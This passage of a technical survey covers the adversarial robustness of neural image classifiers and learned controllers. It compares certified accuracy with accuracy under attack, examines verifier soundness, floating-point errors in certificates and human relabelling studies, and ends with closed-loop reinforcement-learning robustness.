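**accuracy under attack − certified accuracy = missed adversarial examples + loose bounds**

Here "missed adversarial examples" means the share of images on which the attack finds no error even though some allowed perturbation causes one. "Loose bounds" means the share of correctly classified, robust images that the verifier fails to certify.

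Melis and colleagues give both figures for the networks they trained with their certified method and for the teacher networks, which they trained only against attacks. All limits in the table are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Test set | ε | Training | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | certified | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | certified | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
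| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | certified | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | certified | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | certified | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | attacks only | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | attacks only | 33.16% | about 0% | about 33 |

When the gap is small, there can be only a few robust images that the verifier failed to certify and a few vulnerable images that the attack failed to break. On digits at 0.1, AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.02% of the images, or two in 10,000. A large gap doesn't show how many images of each kind it contains. The teacher's 72 points could consist almost entirely of robust images that the verifier can't handle, or include many images that a better attack would break.

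The "about 0%" entries are rough estimates because each is based on only ten test images. A verifier that could certify 20% of all images would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

Changing only the verifier shows how much of a gap comes from loose bounds. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares α,β-CROWN with a new verifier based on second-order cone programming (convex optimisation that allows curved constraints). On 200 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255, one network kept 51% accuracy under PGD. α,β-CROWN certified 49% and the new verifier 50%, so at least half of the two-point gap was due to α,β-CROWN.

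At ε = 2/255, both verifiers certified 39.5% of the same 200 images, and 39.5% survived PGD. The network's robust accuracy on these images is therefore exactly 39.5%, and neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof can change it. As an estimate for new images, this figure has a sampling error of about ±7 percentage points.

### What a complete verifier settles

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves each input robust or finds an adversarial example, so it can show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from adversarial examples the attack missed. In the example from the start, a verifier certified 40 of 100 images, an attack broke 35, and 25 remained undecided. If a complete verifier then proves 18 of those 25 robust and finds adversarial examples for the other seven, robust accuracy is 58%. Loose bounds caused 18 points of the 25-point gap, and missed adversarial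 examples caused the other seven.

The verifier has a time limit, so some images are neither certified nor shown to have an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts for the competition networks trained with MTL-IBP. If timeouts occur only on correctly classified images, subtracting the certified and timed-out shares from clean accuracy gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but for which α,β-CROWN found an adversarial example.

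| Network | ε | Certified | Adversarial example found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 8/255 | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, wider | 1/255 | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

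At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider and narrower networks have known adversarial examples for almost the same share of inputs. The wider network's lower certified accuracy therefore comes from verifier timeouts and is not evidence that the extra width made it less robust.

To measure how many adversarial examples an ordinary attack misses, one would also have to count separately the ones the verifier found only after its initial attack failed.

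### An ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack

Papers often report certified accuracy in one norm and accuracy under attack in another. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia et al., ICLR 2026) presents HyCAS, a defence that combines layers that have bounded Lipschitz constants with random noise inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 44.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 70.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

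The 44.3% is a lower bound on robust accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations, and the 70.1% is an upper bound on robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations. They can't be combined into a single range, because neither perturbation set contains the other. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74, far outside the certified radius. Changing a single number by 0.7 stays within that radius but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit by a factor of more than twenty.

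Dhar and colleagues name "norm mismatch" as one reason for the gap. Converted to the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius of 0.75 guarantees robustness only up to 3.5/255. A guarantee at 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. At the same noise level, HyCAS has 23.4% certified accuracy at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the lower bound to compare with the 70.1% is between 12.5% and 23.4%.

Even this bracket requires both figures to come from the same trained network, and they seem not to. The training recipe for certification adds Gaussian noise to the images, while the one for the attack tests uses adversarial training. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, accuracy without an attack is 97.2% in the certified results and 74.6% in the attack results. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 60.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 is 53.1%. In a matched comparison, a certified accuracy above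 the accuracy under attack would prove that something was wrong, but it has no significance here.

Dhar and colleagues describe HyCAS as narrowing the gap between certified and measured robustness, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure anything, whether it shrinks or grows. Their ablation adds the parts of the defence one at a time, starting from a smoothing baseline with 32.4% certified robustness and 57.5% robustness under attack, a difference of 25.1 points. The complete defence raises both figures by about 12 points, and the difference is 25.8.

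The attack may also have been too weak. The attacker searched for adversarial inputs using one fixed draw of the network's internal noise, but the test used a fresh draw. Averaging gradients over many draws, which helped to break the CrossMax defence, might lower the 70.1%. Dhar and colleagues attribute the result to smoother gradients rather than gradient masking, but they would need an adaptive attack to establish this.

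### Rounding errors

A valid certificate rules out any adversarial example within its radius, so a successful attack there means that there is an error or that the certificate and the attack apply to different functions. One common cause is that the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, while the computer rounds after every operation.

A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds the network's calculations. Consider the small network m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (100, 0.4) its label is A and its ℓ∞ robust radius is exactly 0.4, so a certificate for 0.39 is correct. The point (100, 0.04) is 0.36 away, within the certified radius. There the two sums are 100.04 and 99.96. If the computer keeps only three significant digits, both round to 100, so m becomes zero and the label changes to B.

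Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and the resulting rounding errors can make a certificate wrong. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs at the very edge of what a complete verifier would certify, and found adversarial examples within the certified limit. In the same year Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks whose behaviour differs radically from what a complete verifier computes, and used the method to add a backdoor that the verifier did not detect.

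A complete verifier's answer has no margin for rounding error. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the robust radius, and that margin might make them safer. Toby Murray tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (March 2026), using the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could make it wrong.

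Murray ran three searches for false certificates:

- Starting near decision boundaries, the search found false certificates for all three image networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.
- At the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found none.
- After Murray altered the networks' weights, the same attack found 24 false certificates on digits, 204 on clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10.

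The alteration adds a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the addition and subtraction nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In floating point, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, much as x₁ = 100 does in the small network. The alteration lowers the digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The risk is therefore greatest when someone else supplies the network.

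No larger Lipschitz constant can solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's new certifier instead subtracts a separate bound E on the rounding errors and certifies an input only if

**margin − L·ε − E > 0**

for every competing class, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. E covers the rounding at the input itself and at every other point within ε. The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, at a cost in genuine ones. The table gives the share of test inputs that received a certificate.

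| Data | ℓ2 limit | Exact arithmetic | Floating point | Floating point, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

The fall from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10 means that fewer inputs could be proven robust. Murray's attack broke none of the certificates at this limit. The worst-case rounding bound E grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large relative to the small ε, so E was on average slightly larger than the whole Lipschitz term. The character network, which has the same architecture, lost only 1.2 points. Running the network in double precision too, and measuring how far the two results differ, tightens E and recovers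 about half of the loss on CIFAR-10.

These shares include certificates for wrong labels. Certified accuracy, which excludes them, fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 images are not robust. The share of images neither certified nor shown to be non-robust is 20.5% in exact arithmetic and 47.7% with the worst-case rounding bound.

Randomized smoothing has the same flaw in another form. Its theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, which limits how differently any classifier can treat them. In floating point, the last digits of a noisy number can reveal which number the noise was added to, and a base classifier could use this to tell the two inputs apart. In 2022, Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay at a distance of 0.8.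 They also developed a corrected procedure for images with a fixed number of brightness levels. On the classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing at about the same speed, so the flaw seems to matter little unless someone designs a network to exploit it.

### Counterexamples within a tolerance

Rounding also complicates VNN-COMP, the verification competition, when one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample. The penalty for one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen right ones. The tool that reports the counterexample must submit the input to support its claim, and the organisers run the network on that input and check the output.

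Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changes what is being tested. A network can be robust to every change up to 8/255 but fail at a slightly larger one. A proof of robustness at 8/255 is then correct, but under the old rule the larger change could still count as a valid counterexample.

The 2026 rules treat the input and the output differently:

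| Submitted input | Network's output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| within the limits exactly | violates the property exactly | full points, and tools that reported a proof are wrong |
| within the limits exactly | violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | full points, but no penalty for tools that reported a proof |
| outside the limits, however slightly | any | not a correct counterexample |

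Two contradictory answers can therefore still earn points when the output is almost exactly on the boundary. Ladner and colleagues accept this as a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so another version could classify such a case differently. The organisers fixed the software version to make the results reproducible.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Programming errors can also make proofs unsound, and comparing tools doesn't always reveal them. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

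Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built problems for which they already knew a counterexample that attacks would not easily find. They planted each one as follows:

1. Choose an input, a random perturbation within ε and a random wrong label.
2. Train the network to give the perturbed input the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the point easier for an attack to find.
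3. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network robust to the perturbations that attacks find. Keep the perturbations from several recent rounds, since training on new ones alone tends to undo earlier progress.
4. Run a stronger attack afterwards and discard every problem whose counterexample it finds, along with those where the planting failed.

The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 problems with hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every answer is "not robust". Any robustness proof for one of those 206 problems must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

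The planted problems also show that accuracy under attack can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. On these 206 inputs, accuracy is 100% under the attacks used to select them, while robust accuracy is zero. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to produce this result, so it doesn't indicate how often adversarial examples are this hard to find in ordinary networks.

VNN-COMP has since adopted the idea. Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. Any proof a tool reports there is therefore false, but a developer who knows this could program the tool never to report one. Another benchmark, built from logical formulas, has 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, so it can reveal mistakes in both directions. A verifier that passes such tests may still have bugs that they don't trigger.

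### What a correct certificate says about security

Wrong predictions and already altered inputs can have certificates too, even when the mathematics and the software are correct. Cullen and colleagues raise this objection and warn that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security" to users who overlook it.

In Murray's results for exact arithmetic, 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 images received a certificate, but only 35.95% received one for the right label. More than one in five certificates were therefore for wrong predictions. For the particle collisions, about one in four were.

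A certificate can protect against an already altered input if its radius is at least as large as the distance the attacker could move the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use, in which the system computes the certificate on the input it receives. Call this input x′ and the unaltered original x. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the certificate at x′ covers a radius of at least ε, then x lies inside the certified region. Both inputs therefore get the same label, so the attack did not change the label. If that label is wrong, the model would have made the same error on x without the attack.

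In the small network, suppose the original input is (1, 0.05), with label A, and the attacker's ℓ∞ limit is 0.1. Moving the input to (1, −0.05) changes the label to B. The robust radius at that point is 0.05, so a system that requires a certificate for 0.1 rejects the input. An attacker who ignores the limit can move the input to (1, −0.5), where the radius is 0.5. The system then accepts the wrong label with a valid certificate.

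Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the certified limit. They question whether real attackers will, since rotating or shifting an image usually changes it by more than a norm limit allows. Their objection is therefore strongest against a system that accepts any certificate, however small, or that cannot enforce the limit, and weaker where the input format restricts the attacker.

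Such restrictions can require a different certificate. If an attacker can add up to ten keywords to a PDF file but remove none, the original is the received file with up to ten keywords removed, so the certificate must cover removals. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set of removals the inverse of the attacker's perturbation set. For norm limits the two sets are the same, because the distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x.

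Cullen and colleagues suggest that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information available to a system. A missing certificate would be of little use as an alarm on the CIFAR-10 network above, because more than half of the unaltered images have no certificate even in exact arithmetic. Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates help attackers by showing where no adversarial example can be, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. Restricting access can hinder an outsider who has to query the system, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute the certificates anyway.

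## Human tests of the perturbation set and the cost in accuracy

Most of the robustness figures so far rely on the assumption that an allowed perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Only people can check this assumption. If an allowed perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, attacks and verifiers still count "3" as correct and "5" as an error.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different true label. If ε is below ε*(x), the assumption holds at x. If ε is above it, a model with a certificate at x must be wrong about at least one allowed input.

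### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such perturbations of handwritten digits:

1. Take a test digit and the training images of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images to line them up with the digit.
3. Pick a close match and move each pixel of the digit towards it by at most ε.

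One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label.

| ℓ∞ limit | Successful, made by program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Ordinary disagreement can't explain these figures, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. At a limit of 0.4, an adversary can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2.

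Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit. It kept the original label for 96% of the program-made digits but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Both agreement figures equal the share of digits that people did not relabel, which is expected because the model almost never changes its answer. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer for many allowed inputs. These inputs are adversarial examples only under the error-region definition.

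The same problem affects the smaller limit of 0.3, at which Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of the test digits. If people would relabel some allowed version of at least 21% of the digits, then at least 15% are both certified and open to relabelling. The 21% comes from only 100 digits, so the 15% is a rough estimate.

At a perturbation size of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the relabelled digits, while five robust models agreed on 0% to 19%. This comparison covers only about 21 images, but agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations.

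Excessively robust models can still score well on standard tests because the test digits are so uniform. In this data set, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. People wouldn't use that clue, but a model can, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

### Photographs at the usual limit

The digit limits are more than nine times the 8/255 limit commonly used for CIFAR-10. Using the smaller limit, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far additional computing power could raise accuracy under attack and whether people can read the images that defeat the best model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

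They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

**loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E**

For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit gives α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Neither reduces E, so the predicted ceiling on accuracy is about 90%, which is what the paper's conversion gives for a loss of 0.48.

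That estimate of the ceiling is uncertain. With the image quality of one of the better generators, E rises to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%. A second formula, fitted to more of the data, gives about 87% even for perfect images. All of these figures are for a PGD attack that leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the laws to choose the size of a new network and its training set. The network had 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The previous best under AutoAttack was about 71%, and the leaderboard's best model has since reached 75.28%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their own network took somewhat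 more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude.

AutoAttack succeeded against the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and got about 36% wrong on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

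That agreement may be partly a coincidence. The team's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which means they also misread between 11% and 15% of the originals. About three or four of the ten points of human error would therefore have occurred without any attack. The team also had few labellers, and they knew the data set well.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that the picture no longer fits its label. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the pictures. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had produced a recognisable picture of the wrong class.

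### Counterexamples that an expert would excuse

Verifiers also produce such images. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until a network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so an expert would not count the network's answer as an error.

To estimate how common this is, they replaced the expert with a group of other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. They excused a counterexample if about 30% of the group gave the same label as the network. They report rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each rate matches the counts for only one network. The counts across all the networks tested give 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

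Afzal and colleagues then checked by eye the counterexamples for one network of each kind. They judged 79 of 695 digit counterexamples (11.4%) and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (5.7%) excusable. The classifiers had missed many of these and wrongly excused some others.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a much higher share, 28%, at nearly the same limit on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different criteria, but they also tested different networks. The CIFAR-10 network whose counterexamples Afzal and colleagues checked by eye had one for 92% of the images, so a change that didn't alter what the picture showed was usually enough to fool it. A very robust network withstands most such changes, so an attack on it succeeds more often by changing what the picture shows. As networks become more robust, label-changing perturbations will probably account for a growing share of their measured errors.

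### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. With numbers filled in, it works as follows:

1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Create one strong feature, which equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise.
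3. Create 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean to −0.03y. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The adversary can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

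No classifier can combine the two advantages. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so they contradict the strong feature in about 95% of inputs, and in these cases the strong feature is right. In unaltered inputs, they contradict it only about 5% of the time, and there the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of unaltered inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the contradictions. The same limit applies under attack, so it is then right at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. In general, robust accuracy in this problem is at most 19 times the clean error rate.

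More training data would not help, because the argument covers every possible classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the argument as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof does not assume linearity.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real image classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding distance is 0.094 once three faulty examples out of 73,257 are excluded.

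If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust to every change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. A dog picture altered by less than r is within r of the original picture and more than r from every cat picture. The problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues has no such separation, because normally distributed features can take any value. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, but acknowledge that they measured samples and not the whole distribution.

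That caveat matters because a sample from the constructed problem would pass the same test, even though the trade-off holds there. Among 60,000 points drawn with the numbers above, even the closest two with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some weak feature, far more than the adversary's 0.06. Wide gaps between sampled images are normal in high dimensions and don't show that the classes are separated.

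Separation also doesn't guarantee that altered images keep their true labels. For CIFAR-10, r would be 27/255 (0.106), but Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. A classifier robust up to 27/255 would therefore misclassify some of the altered images.

The training experiments by Yang and colleagues are stronger evidence that part of the cost is avoidable. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had these accuracies:

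| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.84% | 93.45% |
| Test | 83.51% | 43.51% |

The network was accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on new ones. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce such gaps. For one method on SVHN, it raised clean test accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and test accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as hard to handle.

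Morris and colleagues prove a limit on how far the decision boundary moves when a classifier is made robust, for two classes and classifiers of unlimited flexibility. Under certain conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the latter boundary is smooth. The result does not limit how many errors this movement causes. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the dimension, so the bound may be very loose for images. The version for finite data also assumes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ images.

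### Accuracy gaps on the leaderboard

In July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the RobustBench models with published figures for ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average shortfall of the robust models in percentage points.

| Test set and limit | Models matched | Shortfall, all matches | Shortfall, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
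| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Matching by architecture removes only one source of difference between the models, although Bunzel writes that it isolates the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary models come from other laboratories, with different training recipes and often different data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row used additional training data, which probably makes the measured loss of accuracy too small. For 94 of the 184 matched models, no figure was available for the exact architecture, so the comparison uses a figure for a related one. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact. The leaderboard also ranks models by accuracy under attack, so its entrants had a reason to sacrifice clean accuracy.

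Tsipras and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same CIFAR-10 architecture with and without adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered it to 89.64% at ε = 2/255 and 79.57% at ε = 8/255. On digits, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 caused no loss. The loss in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task and on ε.

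Even a perfectly controlled comparison measures only the drop in accuracy from a particular training method. Yang and colleagues disagree with Tsipras and colleagues about the smallest drop that any classifier could achieve, and average gaps between existing models can't settle that question.

Perturbations that change an image's correct label may explain some of the loss in accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training still teaches the network to label it a horse. The researchers did not measure how much training on such images lowers accuracy.

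### Alternatives to norm limits

The simplest remedy is to keep the norm limit and remove invalid images from the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues did this, their network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. But this removes photographs that one attack on one network made invalid, and the same photographs may have other adversarial examples that people can still recognize. The correction works for attack results but not for proofs, because people can inspect a few thousand altered images but not the about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single photograph that a certificate covers.

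Another option is to replace the norm with a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that matches perfectly is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. Any practical distance will therefore contain errors, and so will a certificate based on it.

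Rotations and small shifts avoid this difficulty, because people can decide in advance that they don't change a digit. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted digits with bounded noise added. These networks matched people's labels more often than other robust networks, but those trained for large limits still did worse than an ordinary network. The robustness test combined a list of rotations and shifts with PGD, so its result is only an upper bound on robustness. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen proved bounds for such changes, but only for networks of at most about 2,000 neurons. Physical changes such as stickers are harder to describe mathematically.

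Afzal and colleagues keep the perturbation set unchanged but relax the requirement on the output. They use a group of classifiers to list the acceptable labels for each original image, and the network may output any of them. A verifier needs only a small change to check this. On one digit network, the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000, and the share of excusable counterexamples fell from 11.4% to 3.2%. The proof is still exact, but it now depends on the labels the group accepts. If the group wrongly accepts "6" for a clear 0, an adversary can cause that error without violating the certificate.

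## Robustness of learned controllers in a closed loop

A controller and the system it steers, called the plant, form a closed loop. Each action changes the next sensor reading, so an error can shrink or grow with each pass through the loop. The failures that matter are crashes and unfinished tasks. The earlier condition for controllers limits the change in a single action, which is not enough because a changed action may cause neither failure.

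### Why a less sensitive controller can be worse

Let xₜ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane at step t, and suppose that

**xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = −k(xₜ + eₜ) and |eₜ| ≤ ε**

Without steering, the distance grows by 20% per step. The controller steers back by k times the measured distance, where k is called the gain. The adversary adds an error eₜ to each measurement. Substituting the action into the first equation gives xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − k)xₜ − keₜ.

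With k = 0.7, the effect of the starting distance halves at every step. The errors contribute at most 0.7ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.4ε, so the vehicle settles within 1.4ε of the centre. An adversary who always chooses eₜ = −ε pushes the vehicle towards a distance of 1.4ε, so no smaller bound is possible.

With k = 0.1, an error changes the action by at most 0.1ε, a seventh as much. But now xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − 0.1eₜ, so any distance from the centre grows by 10% per step even with a perfect sensor. If the vehicle starts at the centre and eₜ is always −ε, it is 116ε away after 50 steps.

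| Gain k | Largest change in one action | Eventual distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1ε | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | at most 3ε |
| 0.7 | 0.7ε | at most 1.4ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | at most 1.2ε |
| 2.0 | 2ε | at most 10ε |

Up to a gain of 1.2, a more sensitive controller does better. Beyond that it overcorrects.

### Perturbations and failures

An adversary can interfere with the loop in three places. The figures below are for k = 0.7.

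- Observations: the controller receives a false reading, but the vehicle itself doesn't move. The eventual distance is at most 1.4ε.
- Actions: the adversary adds up to η to each action. The eventual distance is at most 2η.
- Dynamics: the plant behaves differently, for example because of a heavier load or an icy road. The controller copes if the growth factor rises from 1.2 to anything below 1.7, and fails from there on.

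In a closed loop, robustness can mean safety, stability or a high worst-case return. A safe system never enters a specified set of bad states. If the lane ends at a distance of 1 and the vehicle starts inside it, the controller with k = 0.7 keeps the vehicle inside for every ε up to about 0.71, because 0.5 + 0.7ε is then at most 1. A stable system returns to its target and stays near it. The return is the sum of the rewards at each step, and the worst-case return is the lowest sum an adversary can force. These requirements can conflict. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space is safe but receives no reward.

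The robust radius also has a closed-loop counterpart. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) fixes an acceptable loss of return and studies how far the sensor's behaviour can deviate from its model before the loss exceeds that limit. If the vehicle above may end up at most 0.7 from the centre, the largest tolerable deviation for k = 0.7 is ε = 0.5.

### Adversaries that falsify observations

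Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy or agent, by trial and error to collect a high return. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that policies trained with each of three algorithms to play four Atari games were vulnerable to adversarial examples. The attacks came from image classification and treated each frame separately.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

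1. The environment is in a state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from the perturbation set B(s).
3. The agent chooses its action as if it were in ŝ.
4. The environment pays a reward r and moves to a new state s′, both of which depend on the true state s and the action.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case return V from each state satisfies

**V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of r + γV(s′)**

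where γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The term V(s′) makes the adversary plan ahead. It may allow a good reward now if the next state is one from which it can do more damage.

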